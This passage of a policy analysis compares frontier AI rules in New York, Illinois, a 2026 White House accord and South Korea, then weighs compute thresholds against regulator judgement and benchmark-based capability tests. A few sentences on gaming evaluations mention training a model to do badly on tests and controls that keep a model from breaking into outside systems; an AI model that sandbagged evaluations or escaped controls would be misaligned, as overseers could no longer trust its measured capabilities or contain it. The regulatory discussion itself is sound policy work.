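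New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, she complained in a memorandum that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports. She had already agreed changes with the legislature, and she signed them on 27 March 2026, bringing the law much closer to California's. The two states now require identical frameworks and transparency reports, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, and define catastrophic risk in the same way.

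New York's deadline for reporting incidents is much shorter than California's, at 72 hours, as the law-firm alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes. A company serving customers in both states will have to meet New York's deadline, so California's extra twelve days will probably be of little practical use to it.

New York also requires a large developer to file a disclosure statement before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in the state. The statement must include the developer's contact details and, if it is privately or closely held, information about its owners. The developer also pays a share of the cost of administering these filings, as Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* explains. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day. For other violations, AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments* lists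 maximum penalties of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, a tenth of the figures in the original bill.

Of the three state laws, New York's gives an agency the most discretion. It creates an office within the Department of Financial Services, the state's regulator of banks and insurers, and lets the office adopt rules to implement the Act as needed, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*. The office could presumably develop the Act's duties over time, for example by specifying what an incident report must contain. It probably could not change the 10^26 threshold, because American agencies ordinarily cannot use their power to implement a statute to rewrite its terms. The legislature therefore still largely decides who has those duties.

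Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Like California's law, it distinguishes large frontier developers, those with revenues above $500 million, from other frontier developers. Unlike the other two states, Illinois requires each large developer to hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after the company first qualifies, whichever is later.

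The auditor must have expertise in frontier model safety and no financial conflict of interest. The developer must give the auditor access to its records, including unredacted versions of anything it has published under the Act, although the law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that the developer can insist on security and confidentiality measures. The auditor reports on whether the developer has substantially complied with the framework requirements. Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* adds that the auditor assesses internal controls, and that the developer must publish a summary and a redacted report and send both to the state.

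These audits address a weakness in California's law. To find out whether a company follows its framework, California's Attorney General has to rely on published documents, incident reports and whistleblowers, or start an investigation. In Illinois, an auditor with access to the company's files will check every year. But the auditor checks compliance with a framework the company wrote itself, so a company with an undemanding framework could pass. The auditor may be able to suggest improvements, because the report must include recommendations, according to DLA Piper (2026).

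A private firm that the company chooses and pays therefore makes the first judgement about compliance. Crowell's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* explains that the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and the state's Attorney General oversee and enforce the law, with higher penalties for repeat violations. It says the duty to publish and follow a framework also begins in 2028. By then, the same companies will have been under California's version for two years, so the first auditors should have a record to examine.

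Some summaries exaggerate the differences between the states. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) presents Illinois as going further than California by requiring an anonymous internal reporting channel, monthly updates to the reporting employee and quarterly summaries to directors. California's SB 53 already requires all three from large frontier developers. The same firm says New York has no whistleblower provisions.

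Crowell notes that the three laws apply to any developer whose models are accessible to users in the states that passed them, which in effect means every major frontier developer in the world. DLA Piper calls the result "an emerging de facto national standard".

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, exactly a year after Newsom signed SB 53, President Trump and leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's preferred term for AI. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is part of SpaceX. The document consists of a page of text and a page of signatures. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of control that it recommends for companies training and deploying frontier models:

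- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and keep it from breaking into outside systems;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses the controls;
- an independent committee of the board that oversees the work and receives the reports of both the internal team and the auditor.

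The accord has no compute threshold because it applies to the companies that signed it. It also had no dates until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, each company is to form its internal team, hire its external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls by 31 December 2026. It is to have minimum internal standards for those controls in place by 31 January 2027.

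The companies also "will aim to" have a board committee meet by the end of January to review compliance, according to a White House statement quoted in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, in The Jerusalem Post). Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could meet the December deadline by hiring an auditor who had not yet started work. Illinois requires companies to publish a version of the audit report, but the accord's auditor reports to a committee of the company's own board.

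The accord does not make these promises legally enforceable. It creates no new regulatory requirements, and Trump called it "morally binding". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told reporters that it was only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*), while the Trump adviser David Sacks praised the companies for "accepting responsibility". According to the text, it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

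State law could still give some of the promises legal force. If a large developer wrote the accord's controls into its safety framework, California's Attorney General could sue it for failing to follow them. SB 53 also forbids frontier developers from making materially false statements about how they manage catastrophic risk. A large developer that falsely announced that an auditor was monitoring such risks might therefore face a penalty, unless it made the statement reasonably and in good faith. A company would break neither rule by missing the deadline and admitting it. The accord cannot replace California's incident-reporting rules, because none of its four layers sets a standard for such reports.

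The companies also have practical reasons to cooperate. The federal government is a large customer and can put pressure on them in other ways. In June 2026, for example, it used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models. An executive order of 2 June also called for a voluntary framework for federal review of frontier models. That framework was still secret on 9 September, when advocacy groups asked the president to publish it (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). Such pressure can be effective, but a company cannot look up in advance what will lead the government to apply it.

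### South Korea's Basic Act and decree

South Korea has a single national statute, usually called the AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026. Much of it concerns industry promotion, the labelling of AI-generated content and "high-impact" uses in fields such as health care and lending. Article 32 deals with the most powerful systems. It applies to those whose cumulative training compute reaches a level the government sets by presidential decree.

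The decree sets that level at 10^26 FLOP, the American figure, and adds two conditions that a system must also meet. The system must use the most advanced AI technology, and its risks must be capable of widely and seriously affecting people's lives, physical safety or fundamental rights. These extra conditions can only narrow the class of systems covered, whereas the EU can add models to its class by designating them.

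The conditions beyond compute seem to exclude many systems. When the Act took effect, the Ministry of Science and ICT said that no existing system, Korean or foreign, met all the conditions. But a handful of models were thought to have passed 10^26 by mid-2025, and if they had, the compute threshold alone would have covered several systems that the full test did not. A developer above the threshold must also judge what counts as the most advanced technology, which may change from month to month.

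A company that meets the test must identify, assess and mitigate risks throughout the system's life cycle. It must also set up a risk-management system to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and submit the results to the ministry. The statute requires the minister to specify how companies should do this, so the ministry writes the detail that California leaves to the company and the EU leaves mostly to its code. The government can also change the compute threshold by amending the decree, without a vote in the National Assembly. Korea's executive therefore has more control over the scope and content of the duties than agencies have in any of the three American states.

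The sanctions are much weaker. The maximum administrative fine is 30 million won, roughly $20,000. For a breach of Article 32, the ministry must first investigate and order the company to correct or stop what it is doing, and can fine it only if it disobeys. Such a fine would be trivial for a developer that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on a training run, though an order to stop might not be.

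Even those fines are on hold. The ministry announced a grace period of at least a year from January 2026, during which it would advise companies instead of fining them. It would investigate only in exceptional cases, such as those involving deaths or serious violations of rights. Companies' duties have applied since the Act took effect, but no company will have to pay a fine before late January 2027.

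### The regimes side by side

The table covers only the rules for the most capable models. Under the state rules, the frameworks and the highest penalties apply to developers with revenues above $500 million.

| Regime | Trigger | Who can change it | Who writes the detail | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Presumption above 10^25 FLOP, which the provider can rebut, or designation by the Commission | The Commission, by delegated act, subject to veto by Parliament or Council | Independent experts, through the voluntary Code of Practice; standards bodies later; the provider itself if it uses other means | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
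| California, SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations | The legislature, after yearly advice from the Department of Technology | The company, in its own framework | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | More than 10^26 operations | In practice the legislature | The company, in its framework, and the new office in the Department of Financial Services, through rules | Up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones |
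| Illinois, SB 315 (from January 2027, audits from 2028) | Training a frontier model, on California's pattern | In practice the legislature | The company, in its framework, which an outside auditor checks it against | Civil penalties, higher for repeat violations |
| White House accord | A company's signature | The signatories and the White House, by agreement | The companies, under four general headings | None of its own |
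| South Korea, AI Basic Act | At least 10^26 FLOP, the most advanced technology, and wide and serious risk | The government, by amending the decree | The Ministry of Science and ICT | Up to 30 million won for disobeying an order, with fines on hold until at least January 2027 |

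## The case for fixed thresholds

All these regimes except the White House accord start with a threshold for the number of operations used to train a model. Defenders of that choice, few of whom think compute measures danger well, argue that a law needs an inexpensive and predictable way to decide which models deserve attention, and that the other things lawmakers could count are harder to measure or become known too late.

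### When a rule is worth writing

A rule usually costs more to create than a standard, but a standard costs more each time somebody uses it, in lawyers' advice beforehand and in officials' and judges' time afterwards. Kaplow therefore favours rules where similar cases come up often, because the savings on each case eventually cover the cost of drafting. He also expects people to follow a rule more closely than a standard if they can cheaply find out what the rule requires before they act.

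On this reasoning, frontier AI looks like a poor candidate for fixed thresholds, because the heaviest duties may fall on only a few dozen models a year. Suppose, using invented figures, that a precise threshold costs €5 million more to write than a vague standard and saves €50,000 in legal advice and officials' time for each model above it. Recovering the extra cost would take 100 models, or more than three years at 30 models a year, and the threshold might be out of date by then.

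The calculation changes once it includes the models the law doesn't cover. Every company that trains a general-purpose model needs to know whether it has these duties, and most are far below the threshold. If 1,000 of them each save €5,000 in a year because they only have to compare two numbers, the savings cover the threshold's cost that year. So Kaplow's argument holds up fairly well for the question of *who* has the duties, which comes up constantly and in much the same form. It is weaker for the question of *what* those companies must do, because there are few cases and each model may need different safeguards.

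A fixed threshold also limits officials' discretion. According to *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint for federal law from the advocacy group ARI, the Trump administration is "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". A court reviewing such a decision would have few stated criteria by which to judge it.

### Compute as a first filter

In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) give the fullest defence of basing thresholds on training compute, though they first concede that compute is a "very crude proxy for risk". More compute reliably lowers a model's *loss*, its error in predicting its training material or similar material. Researchers call these patterns scaling laws. Lower loss tends to bring better capabilities, and a more capable model can do more damage if someone misuses it or if it fails when people rely on it.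 Because each of these links is imprecise, compute is a less reliable guide to risk than to loss.

They conclude that a compute threshold should be used only to pick out the models that companies and regulators should examine. The findings should then determine which safeguards each model needs. This applies a general principle that the cruder a measure is, the lighter and more easily reversed the duties attached to it should be. Crossing a FLOP threshold is a good enough reason to make a company notify the authorities and test its model, but not to keep the model off the market.

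They allow an exception for a few precautions that cannot wait for test results, such as protecting a very large model from theft during training. But if the model turns out to be harmless, the company should be able to drop these precautions.

Other fields already use numbers in this way. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess the systemic risks they pose. The US Environmental Protection Agency starts its ecological risk assessments by checking whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration, and studies the risk more thoroughly only if it does.

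Compute works well as a filter largely because developers can estimate it before a training run begins, while they can still change their security arrangements, and because outsiders can check it. They can do so without learning trade secrets, because a cloud company knows how many chips a customer rented and for how long, even if it doesn't know what the customer was training. Governments also get some warning. Caputo (2025) points out that regulators can track which companies are gathering the resources for larger runs and use scaling laws to predict roughly how big an advance to expect.

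Training with more compute also costs more, so a compute threshold can exempt small developers without having to mention them. Heim and Koessler estimate that, at 2024 prices and on an optimistic assumption about the cost of renting chips, the final training run costs about $7 million for 10^25 operations and $70 million for 10^26. This protection weakens over time as computation gets cheaper. They cite an estimate that the amount of computation a dollar buys doubles about every 2.1 years. At that rate, a run that costs $70 million would cost about $7 million seven years later.

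Heim and Koessler thought that the EU AI Act mostly used its threshold as they recommended. Their one reservation was that the duty to mitigate risks would go too far if it required the same safeguards for every model above the threshold. They wanted the codes of practice to vary the safeguards with test results, and the 2025 Code does so through its tiers of risk.

### Over-inclusion and under-inclusion

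A rule is *over-inclusive* if it covers cases outside its purpose, and *under-inclusive* if it misses cases within its purpose. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, illustrates both with the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart's example of a rule against vehicles in a park. If the purpose is to protect visitors from diesel fumes, the rule is over-inclusive because it also bans vehicles that emit none. If the purpose is to stop loud music, the rule is under-inclusive because anyone can carry a speaker in on foot.

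Raising a compute threshold reduces the number of harmless models it covers but increases the number of dangerous ones it misses, and lowering it has the opposite effect. Suppose developers train 100 general-purpose models in a year, ten of them dangerous. A threshold of 10^25 FLOP covers 30 models, including eight of the dangerous ones. It therefore misses two dangerous models and imposes unnecessary duties on the developers of 22 harmless ones. If lawmakers raise the threshold to 3 × 10^25, it covers only six harmless models but misses four dangerous ones. If they lower it to 3 × 10^24, it misses only one dangerous model but covers 51 harmless ones.

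A *rebuttable presumption* can reduce both over-inclusion and under-inclusion. Suppose lawmakers choose the lowest of the three thresholds and let providers argue that their models are harmless, and that 35 of the 51 harmless models are exempted as a result. The law then burdens 16 harmless models and misses one dangerous one, which is better on both counts than a conclusive threshold of 10^25. Rebuttal directly corrects only over-inclusion, but it also helps with under-inclusion because lawmakers can set a lower threshold when they know that harmless models can be exempted.

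This depends on how easily a harmless model can be exempted, and on the authority not exempting a dangerous one by mistake. The EU accepts rebuttals only "exceptionally", so most of the 51 models would probably remain covered, and in California none of them could be exempted.

### What else lawmakers could count

In September 2024, Governor Newsom asked three academic leaders to report on how California should govern frontier AI. The resulting *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) compares possible thresholds and groups them by whether they measure the developer, the resources used to build the model (including compute), the model's properties or its effects once in use. Lawmakers should start with the measure closest to their purpose. To spare start-ups, they might count employees or revenue, and to prevent AI-assisted cyberattacks, they might test whether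 a model can find weaknesses in software. But they also have to consider when the measurement will be available, how hard it is to make and whether outsiders can check it.

| What the law counts | When the answer is known | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before training, as an estimate | Ignores how widely people use the model and how much computing it uses after training |
| Money spent on training | Before training, as a budget | Hard to compare between developers |
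| Size of the developer | At any time | Misses small companies with powerful models, and catches large ones that only dabble in AI |
| Capability | During or after training | Experts disagree about which tests to trust |
| Downstream impact | After release | The developer may not know who uses the model, especially if it is open |

An outside check matters because companies may otherwise decide that a law does not apply to them. Bommasani and colleagues cite an earlier New York law on AI that left this decision to the companies and led to widespread "null compliance". Companies did nothing, and nobody could tell whether a given company was breaking the law or was not covered by it.

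The California report and Heim and Koessler disagree about whether compute or capability is easier to verify. Heim and Koessler consider compute easier, because a cloud company can check chip use while a capability test requires access to the model. The California report points out that an outsider can repeat a capability test but can check compute only by monitoring the developer's chips. Which measure is easier to verify depends on who is checking. A regulator with access to a finished model can rerun the tests but cannot recount the training operations, while a cloud company can count the operations but cannot run the tests. A developer that trains in its own data centres has no cloud company to check it, which weakens the case for compute among the largest firms.

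Bommasani and colleagues conclude that lawmakers should not use compute alone, and that if they use it at all, it may work best as an initial filter. This weakens Heim and Koessler's case less than it might seem, since they had proposed compute only as an initial filter. More than 60 people and organisations responded to a draft of the California report. Those who commented on compute thresholds disagreed about whether to keep them, but all accepted that the thresholds had significant flaws.

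### Regulating companies instead of models

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) want lawmakers to keep a fixed threshold but base it on a characteristic of the company. Their sample text covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on certain AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They estimate that five to ten American firms produce frontier systems.

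They argue in part that training compute is becoming less closely tied to capability, as developers get more out of later training and out of letting a model compute for longer when it answers. They also list ambiguities in how to count training compute, such as whether repeated work counts twice when a training run fails and restarts from a saved copy.

But they would have a case even if compute predicted capability perfectly, because some dangers are not properties of any single model. A spy might steal a secret training method and use it to build a powerful model abroad. An employee might sabotage the systems a company uses to control its models. Or a company might own two models, one that is very capable of acting on its own but knows nothing dangerous about biology, and a weaker one that has the dangerous knowledge. The risk comes from using them together, so a law that examines each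 model separately could miss it.

Ball and Ramakrishnan think AI developers are more like banks than drug makers, because they keep running and changing their models after release. A drug ordinarily becomes no riskier after it leaves the factory, so the law can approve it as a product. The law supervises banks themselves because a sound banking product can turn dangerous overnight if the bank's procedures fail. Ball and Ramakrishnan also expect the leading AI companies' spending to change more slowly than the technology, and think legislators with no technical training will find spending easier to follow.

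A threshold based on AI spending would miss DeepSeek, the Chinese company that Bommasani and colleagues cite as proof that a small developer can build a hugely influential and potentially risky model. It would also miss Alder if Alder spent, say, €300 million a year on AI, whatever its models could do. Bommasani and colleagues add that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI may also look small by headcount, and that an ordinary size test could catch a huge company in another industry that is only experimenting with AI. Counting AI spending solves the second of these problems and probably the first.

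In *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, comments published by the Institute for Law & AI, Arnold and Bernardo (2025) object that the special problems of frontier models come from the models themselves, not from who made them. They prefer compute thresholds, combined with other measures.

The $1 billion threshold is also open to dispute, because Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample text counts only research with the "express or foreseeable aim" of producing models that reason at least as well as people do. A company near the threshold could argue about which of its projects had that aim for at least as long as it could argue about restarted training runs. But most of the firms they have in mind may be far enough above $1 billion for this not to matter.

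California's SB 53 in effect combines the two approaches, but it uses a developer's revenue rather than its spending. A start-up that spent $1 billion on research but had very little revenue would meet Ball and Ramakrishnan's trigger but fall outside California's top tier.

### Staying just below the line

Like bank customers who split payments to stay under $10,000, Nvidia has worked around a published limit. In October 2022 the United States began to require a licence for exports of advanced AI chips to China. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* recounts that Nvidia modified its leading chips to fit within the limits and kept selling them in China. A year later the Commerce Department extended the controls to the modified chips, with a rule that took effect in less than a week. Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, warned that if companies redesigned a chip around the new line,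 "I'm going to control it the very next day."

Ball and Ramakrishnan expect AI developers to use the ambiguities in counting compute in a similar way. Regulators would then want to audit training runs, which would be expensive for both sides and would not improve safety.

Heim and Koessler reply that compute is unusually hard to game. A company that trains with less compute, using the same methods, gets a less capable model, which is generally less risky. Capability tests are easier to game, because a company can choose tests that suit it or train a model to do badly on them without losing the ability being tested.

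This reply is weaker than it seems when the cut is small. Alder could cut its training compute by 10%, from 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP to 9.9 × 10^24, and its customers might never notice. But small cuts also do little harm. The trimmed model is no more dangerous than one whose developer had always planned to stop at 9.9 × 10^24, and the threshold was set to leave such models out.

The serious case is a company that would have trained at 5 × 10^25 but finds a way to get the same abilities with a fifth of the compute. It might use *distillation*, training a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. Arnold and Bernardo call this a meaningful obstacle, and suggest that rules aimed at particular uses or risks may have to cover distilled models. Heim and Koessler regard better algorithms as ordinary progress rather than evasion. That is fair to the companies, but a dangerous model below the threshold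 is just as dangerous if its developer wasn't trying to avoid the law.

### Keeping the number up to date

In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of supercomputers, which it defined by speed, in millions of theoretical operations per second. The threshold was 195 in 1991. As ordinary computers improved, the government raised it to 1,500 in 1994, 7,000 in 1996 and 12,300 in 1999, then three more times in 2000, reaching 85,000. By then buyers could link cheap computers into clusters that outperformed most supercomputers, so no limit on a single machine could work. According to *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, the controls stayed in force until 2006, though for nearly seven years the threshold had had no significant connection with their purpose.

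A fixed threshold on training compute can cover more unremarkable models as computing gets cheaper and, at the same time, miss more of the capable ones as algorithms improve. The article gives the example of a simple image classifier that cost $1,000 to train to 93% accuracy in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The largest training runs are also growing about fourfold a year, according to the figures Heim and Koessler used. At that rate, a threshold set at the size of the largest run would be only a tenth of the size of the largest run about 20 months later.

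For this reason Arnold and Bernardo call updating "perhaps the most important element of an AI policy". They assume that any threshold will become obsolete, and they criticise California's vetoed 2024 bill because its final draft provided only for inflation adjustments. They also take seriously legislators' reasons for leaving updating out: companies cannot plan around a changing threshold, an agency may stretch the law to cover ordinary chatbots, and it may lack the expertise to choose a good number. They propose reviews at fixed intervals, a properly funded body to carry them out, and a clause in the statute that limits what an update may do. For example, the clause might allow an updated threshold to cover only the most advanced models in at least one field, or those that materially increase a named risk.

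Even competent officials would have trouble knowing whether to raise or lower a compute threshold. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it, since models now need less compute to reach the same abilities. But if models just above the threshold prove safe, or if society gets better at coping with them, it should rise. Heim and Koessler mention a threshold that adjusts automatically, such as one set at a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run so far. No one would have to decide on each update, but a rival's training run could change a company's legal duties overnight.

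Changing the number will sometimes not be enough, so Bommasani and colleagues want lawmakers to be able to replace the measure itself. The supercomputer controls needed a new measure long before 2006. Someone therefore needs the authority to change such a fixed threshold quickly. Heim and Koessler recommended checking every couple of months whether a threshold is still appropriate, but in the EU, Parliament and the Council normally have three months just to object to a new one.

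## The case for regulators' judgement

If lawmakers let an authority change a threshold, they could go further and let it decide which models the law covers and whether a company's precautions are good enough. Lawmakers know roughly what harm they want to prevent, but they can't know which future models could cause it or which precautions will work, whereas an authority can examine a model before deciding.

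### Deciding what is enough

Schuett and colleagues would start with broad duties, such as reducing the risks from frontier AI to an acceptable level, and give regulators a lot of discretion over how companies meet them. Before releasing a model, a company might have to submit a *safety case*, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the model is safe enough. Regulators could order the company to correct poor practices, and some regulators might work permanently in its offices. Independent evaluators would check the company's main claims.

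Schuett and colleagues give an example of how a precise rule can go wrong. A law could require developers to train models with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings of a model's answers to steer it towards the answers they prefer. Developers relied on this method for years to make models refuse harmful requests. But the paper cites newer research suggesting that intervening on the model's internal representations of harmful behaviour may work better. Such a law would have given companies little reason to look for a better method.

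The recommendation depends on seven assumptions. Risks from frontier AI are poorly understood and changing quickly, and many safety practices are new. Developers are best placed to improve those practices, but their incentives differ from the public interest. Regulators have limited expertise and information, but they can assess a company's practices more easily than they can write detailed rules. Finally, frontier developers can cope with regulatory uncertainty.

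Much of the case for discretion depends on regulators finding it easier to assess what a company has done than to prescribe what it should do. This is plausible, since an official might notice that a company tested its model for only one kind of cyberattack without knowing how to design a complete set of tests. But an official who doesn't know that a danger exists will not notice that the company failed to test for it, which is why Schuett and colleagues also want governments to build expertise urgently.

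The assumption about uncertainty was made with a handful of firms in mind, such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. It looks weaker in the EU, where the threshold also covers companies of Alder's size, which would find it harder to absorb the cost of guessing wrong about what a regulator will accept.

American nuclear regulation began with specific rules and moved towards broader principles in the 1990s, after the rules had failed to prevent the Three Mile Island accident and come to seem too burdensome. Schuett and colleagues expect AI regulation to move in the opposite direction. Nuclear regulators initially knew more than the industry because the military had developed the technology, whereas AI regulators start out knowing less. As best practices emerge and regulators learn, the law can become more specific. Some rules could be specific already, such as one listing the information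 that developers must report about each model.

They would favour detailed rules sooner if adequate safety measures already existed, if outsiders such as academics were as able as companies to develop new ones, or if legal certainty were a central aim, as many companies would say it is.

### Deciding who is covered

California's Governor Newsom argued against judging models by their size when he vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. The bill would have required developers of models above a threshold of training cost and computation to adopt safeguards against catastrophic harm. Newsom (2024) objected that smaller, specialised models might be at least as dangerous as those it covered, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that it applied strict standards to a large system's most basic functions, whether or not anyone used the system in a high-risk setting.

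A regulator with enough discretion could meet both complaints by adding the dangerous small model and exempting harmless uses of the large one. Newsom asked for rules based on evidence about what AI systems can do and how people use them, though, not for such a regulator. Exactly a year later he signed SB 53, which still relies on computation and company size but imposes much lighter duties. His record is therefore a better argument against letting a crude test trigger heavy duties than for letting officials choose the models.

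Even the European Commission's power to designate models might not cover the small, specialised model that worried Newsom, because it applies only to general-purpose models. The criteria for designation include the type of input and output, and the Austrian regulator RTR gives biological sequences as an example. But a small model that only designed proteins would probably not count as general-purpose, however dangerous it was.

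The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK’s Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024) advised the British government on a frontier AI bill it was then drafting. The paper, written with academics and with contributions from industry and civil society, argued that it would be premature to put thresholds in primary legislation. It recommended that Parliament delegate them, along with evaluation metrics, reporting formats and rules on access to models, to authorities with enough expertise and money. According to the paper, regulators would probably need thresholds that combine several imperfect measures, such as compute and training cost, and that change over time.

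Letting an agency set a threshold gives it less discretion than letting it pick individual models. If the agency announces that the threshold will rise to 3 × 10^25 FLOP next January, that single decision applies to everyone, and companies can plan around it. If it designates models one by one, a company below the threshold has to guess whether its model will be next.

The institute also wanted to separate technical advice from enforcement. It recommended that Britain's AI Safety Institute develop tests and report on compliance but not become a regulator, because that would undermine the trust its work with companies depends on. Ministers might temporarily hold the power to penalise companies, with safeguards against political use. This would protect the advisers' independence, but whoever enforced the rules would rely on others to judge whether a model was dangerous.

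### Measuring capability instead of compute

A regulator could also decide whom to cover by testing what models can do. The EU AI Act already defines its systemic-risk class by capability, and uses compute only as a basis for presuming that a model has that capability. From September 2024 to June 2025, the Commission's Joint Research Centre ran a pool of outside experts to work out methods for classifying models, and according to a Commission notice, it published six of their studies in October 2025. The studies do not represent the Commission's position.

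*A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025) sets out a method for combining a model's results on several tests into one score.

The authority first chooses a basket of *benchmarks*, which are standard sets of questions or tasks. They should cover different general abilities. As a rule of thumb, each should cost developers no more than $1,000 to run and take one skilled person no more than three days. The researchers suggest six benchmarks and use four in their worked example. MMLU-Pro tests general knowledge with ten-option questions, GPQA-diamond contains science questions that can take an expert over half an hour, MATH-level-5 contains hard mathematics problems, and HumanEval tests programming.

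Next, the authority builds a table with a row for each model (33 in the example) and a column for each benchmark. It standardises each column by subtracting the average score and dividing by a measure of how widely the scores vary, so that results on different scales can be compared.

*Principal component analysis* is a statistical method that finds the weighted combination of columns along which the rows differ most. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the others, so Hobbhahn and colleagues interpret this combination as general capability. In their example it accounts for 69% of the variation between models. Converted back to ordinary scores, where 1 means every answer is correct, the formula is:

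Score = 3.27 × GPQA-diamond + 2.60 × MMLU-Pro + 2.30 × MATH-level-5 + 1.98 × HumanEval − 5.25

Finally, the authority picks a *reference model* that it considers just on the border of the regulated class. Any model that scores at least as high is regulated. The researchers use OpenAI's GPT-4o as an illustration. The table compares it with Llama 3.1 405B, using the scores that Hobbhahn and colleagues report.

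| Benchmark | Weight | GPT-4o: result and points | Llama 3.1 405B: result and points |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 2.60 | 73.5%, 1.91 | 73.2%, 1.90 |
| GPQA-diamond | 3.27 | 43.9%, 1.44 | 35.9%, 1.17 |
| MATH-level-5 | 2.30 | 47.6%, 1.09 | 45.2%, 1.04 |
| HumanEval | 1.98 | 90.2%, 1.79 | 82.9%, 1.64 |
| Total after subtracting 5.25 | | 0.98 | 0.51 |

With unrounded weights, the totals are 0.99 and 0.52. Llama 3.1 405B is well above the EU's compute threshold, but the capability test would exclude it from the class. OpenAI's o3-mini and o1-mini, which the company sold as smaller, cheaper models, had two of the three highest scores.

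The researchers propose testing in stages to avoid the cost of running the full set of tests on weaker models. A model that scored below 65% on MMLU-Pro would need no further testing. The others would take the science and mathematics tests, with illustrative cut-offs of 40% and 45%, and only those that passed would take the expensive tests, in which a model works through programming tasks as an agent.

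Officials would still make the important choices under the formula, even though it looks like a fixed rule. Nine of the 33 models are in the class if the reference model is GPT-4o, but only two are if it is o1-preview, a stronger OpenAI model. Hobbhahn and colleagues leave the choice of reference model to the authority, on legal, policy and risk grounds. The authority would also make the final decision on which benchmarks to use, perhaps with help from an expert group.

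A company could still predict the result better than under an open-ended power to designate. If the Commission published the formula and the reference model, Alder could calculate its score and see whether it had a good argument for rebutting the presumption.

### Saturation, gaming and late results

A benchmark becomes *saturated* when the leading models get nearly everything right, so their scores no longer distinguish them. Hobbhahn and colleagues would drop a benchmark once the three best models came within one percentage point of the maximum score. They thought that HumanEval might already have been saturated by May 2025. They therefore recommend updating the benchmarks, reference model and testing instructions every six months.

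The updates create a different problem. As the leading models improve, the authority would raise the threshold and older models would drop out of the class, which is consistent with the Act's relative definition. But a model that could help someone build a weapon in January can still do so in July, even if better models have appeared since.

A developer could also cheat by training its model to do badly on the chosen tests or by running them in a way that holds the model back. Schuett and colleagues cite the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which diesel cars ran more cleanly in official tests than on the road, as an example of gaming a rule. Hobbhahn and colleagues would forbid training on the test questions and let the authority use hidden questions. If officials got a much better result with the developer's stated method, their result would count instead of the developer's.

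They also expect companies to avoid low scores because customers would think less of the model. This is a deterrent while the regulator uses the benchmarks that companies advertise. It would weaken if companies switched to advertising newer tests, because few customers would notice a poor result on an old one.

Honest mistakes can matter as much as cheating. In the example, DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model built for step-by-step reasoning, came third from last because it kept running out of space before answering. A regulator that trusted this result would have exempted the model after the first test. The researchers present their table only as a proof of concept, and a regulator would presumably notice an error that large.

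Smaller errors would be harder to spot. Removing any one benchmark and recalculating the scores changed the order of fewer than 5% of the pairs of models. But even with a stable ranking, the classification of models close to the cutoff remains uncertain. Mistral Large scored 0.94, just below GPT-4o, and would have joined the class if it had scored about 1.6 percentage points higher on GPQA-diamond.

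Capability test results also come late, and Hobbhahn and colleagues concede that predicting capability from compute remains difficult. If thieves copied Alder's model in the last week of training, Alder would not yet know its final score, so a duty that depended on that score would not have required Alder to protect the model. Alder could test unfinished versions, but later training might raise the score considerably. A capability test therefore works better as a second stage than as a replacement for compute. Compute could trigger the duties that start before or during training, and capability could trigger those that apply at release.

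### Testing for danger directly

General ability is still only a proxy for danger. *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025), a companion study by one of the same researchers, proposes that a model could enter the class either because of its general capabilities or because safety benchmarks show that it tends to cause particular harms, such as helping with cyberattacks or chemical weapons.

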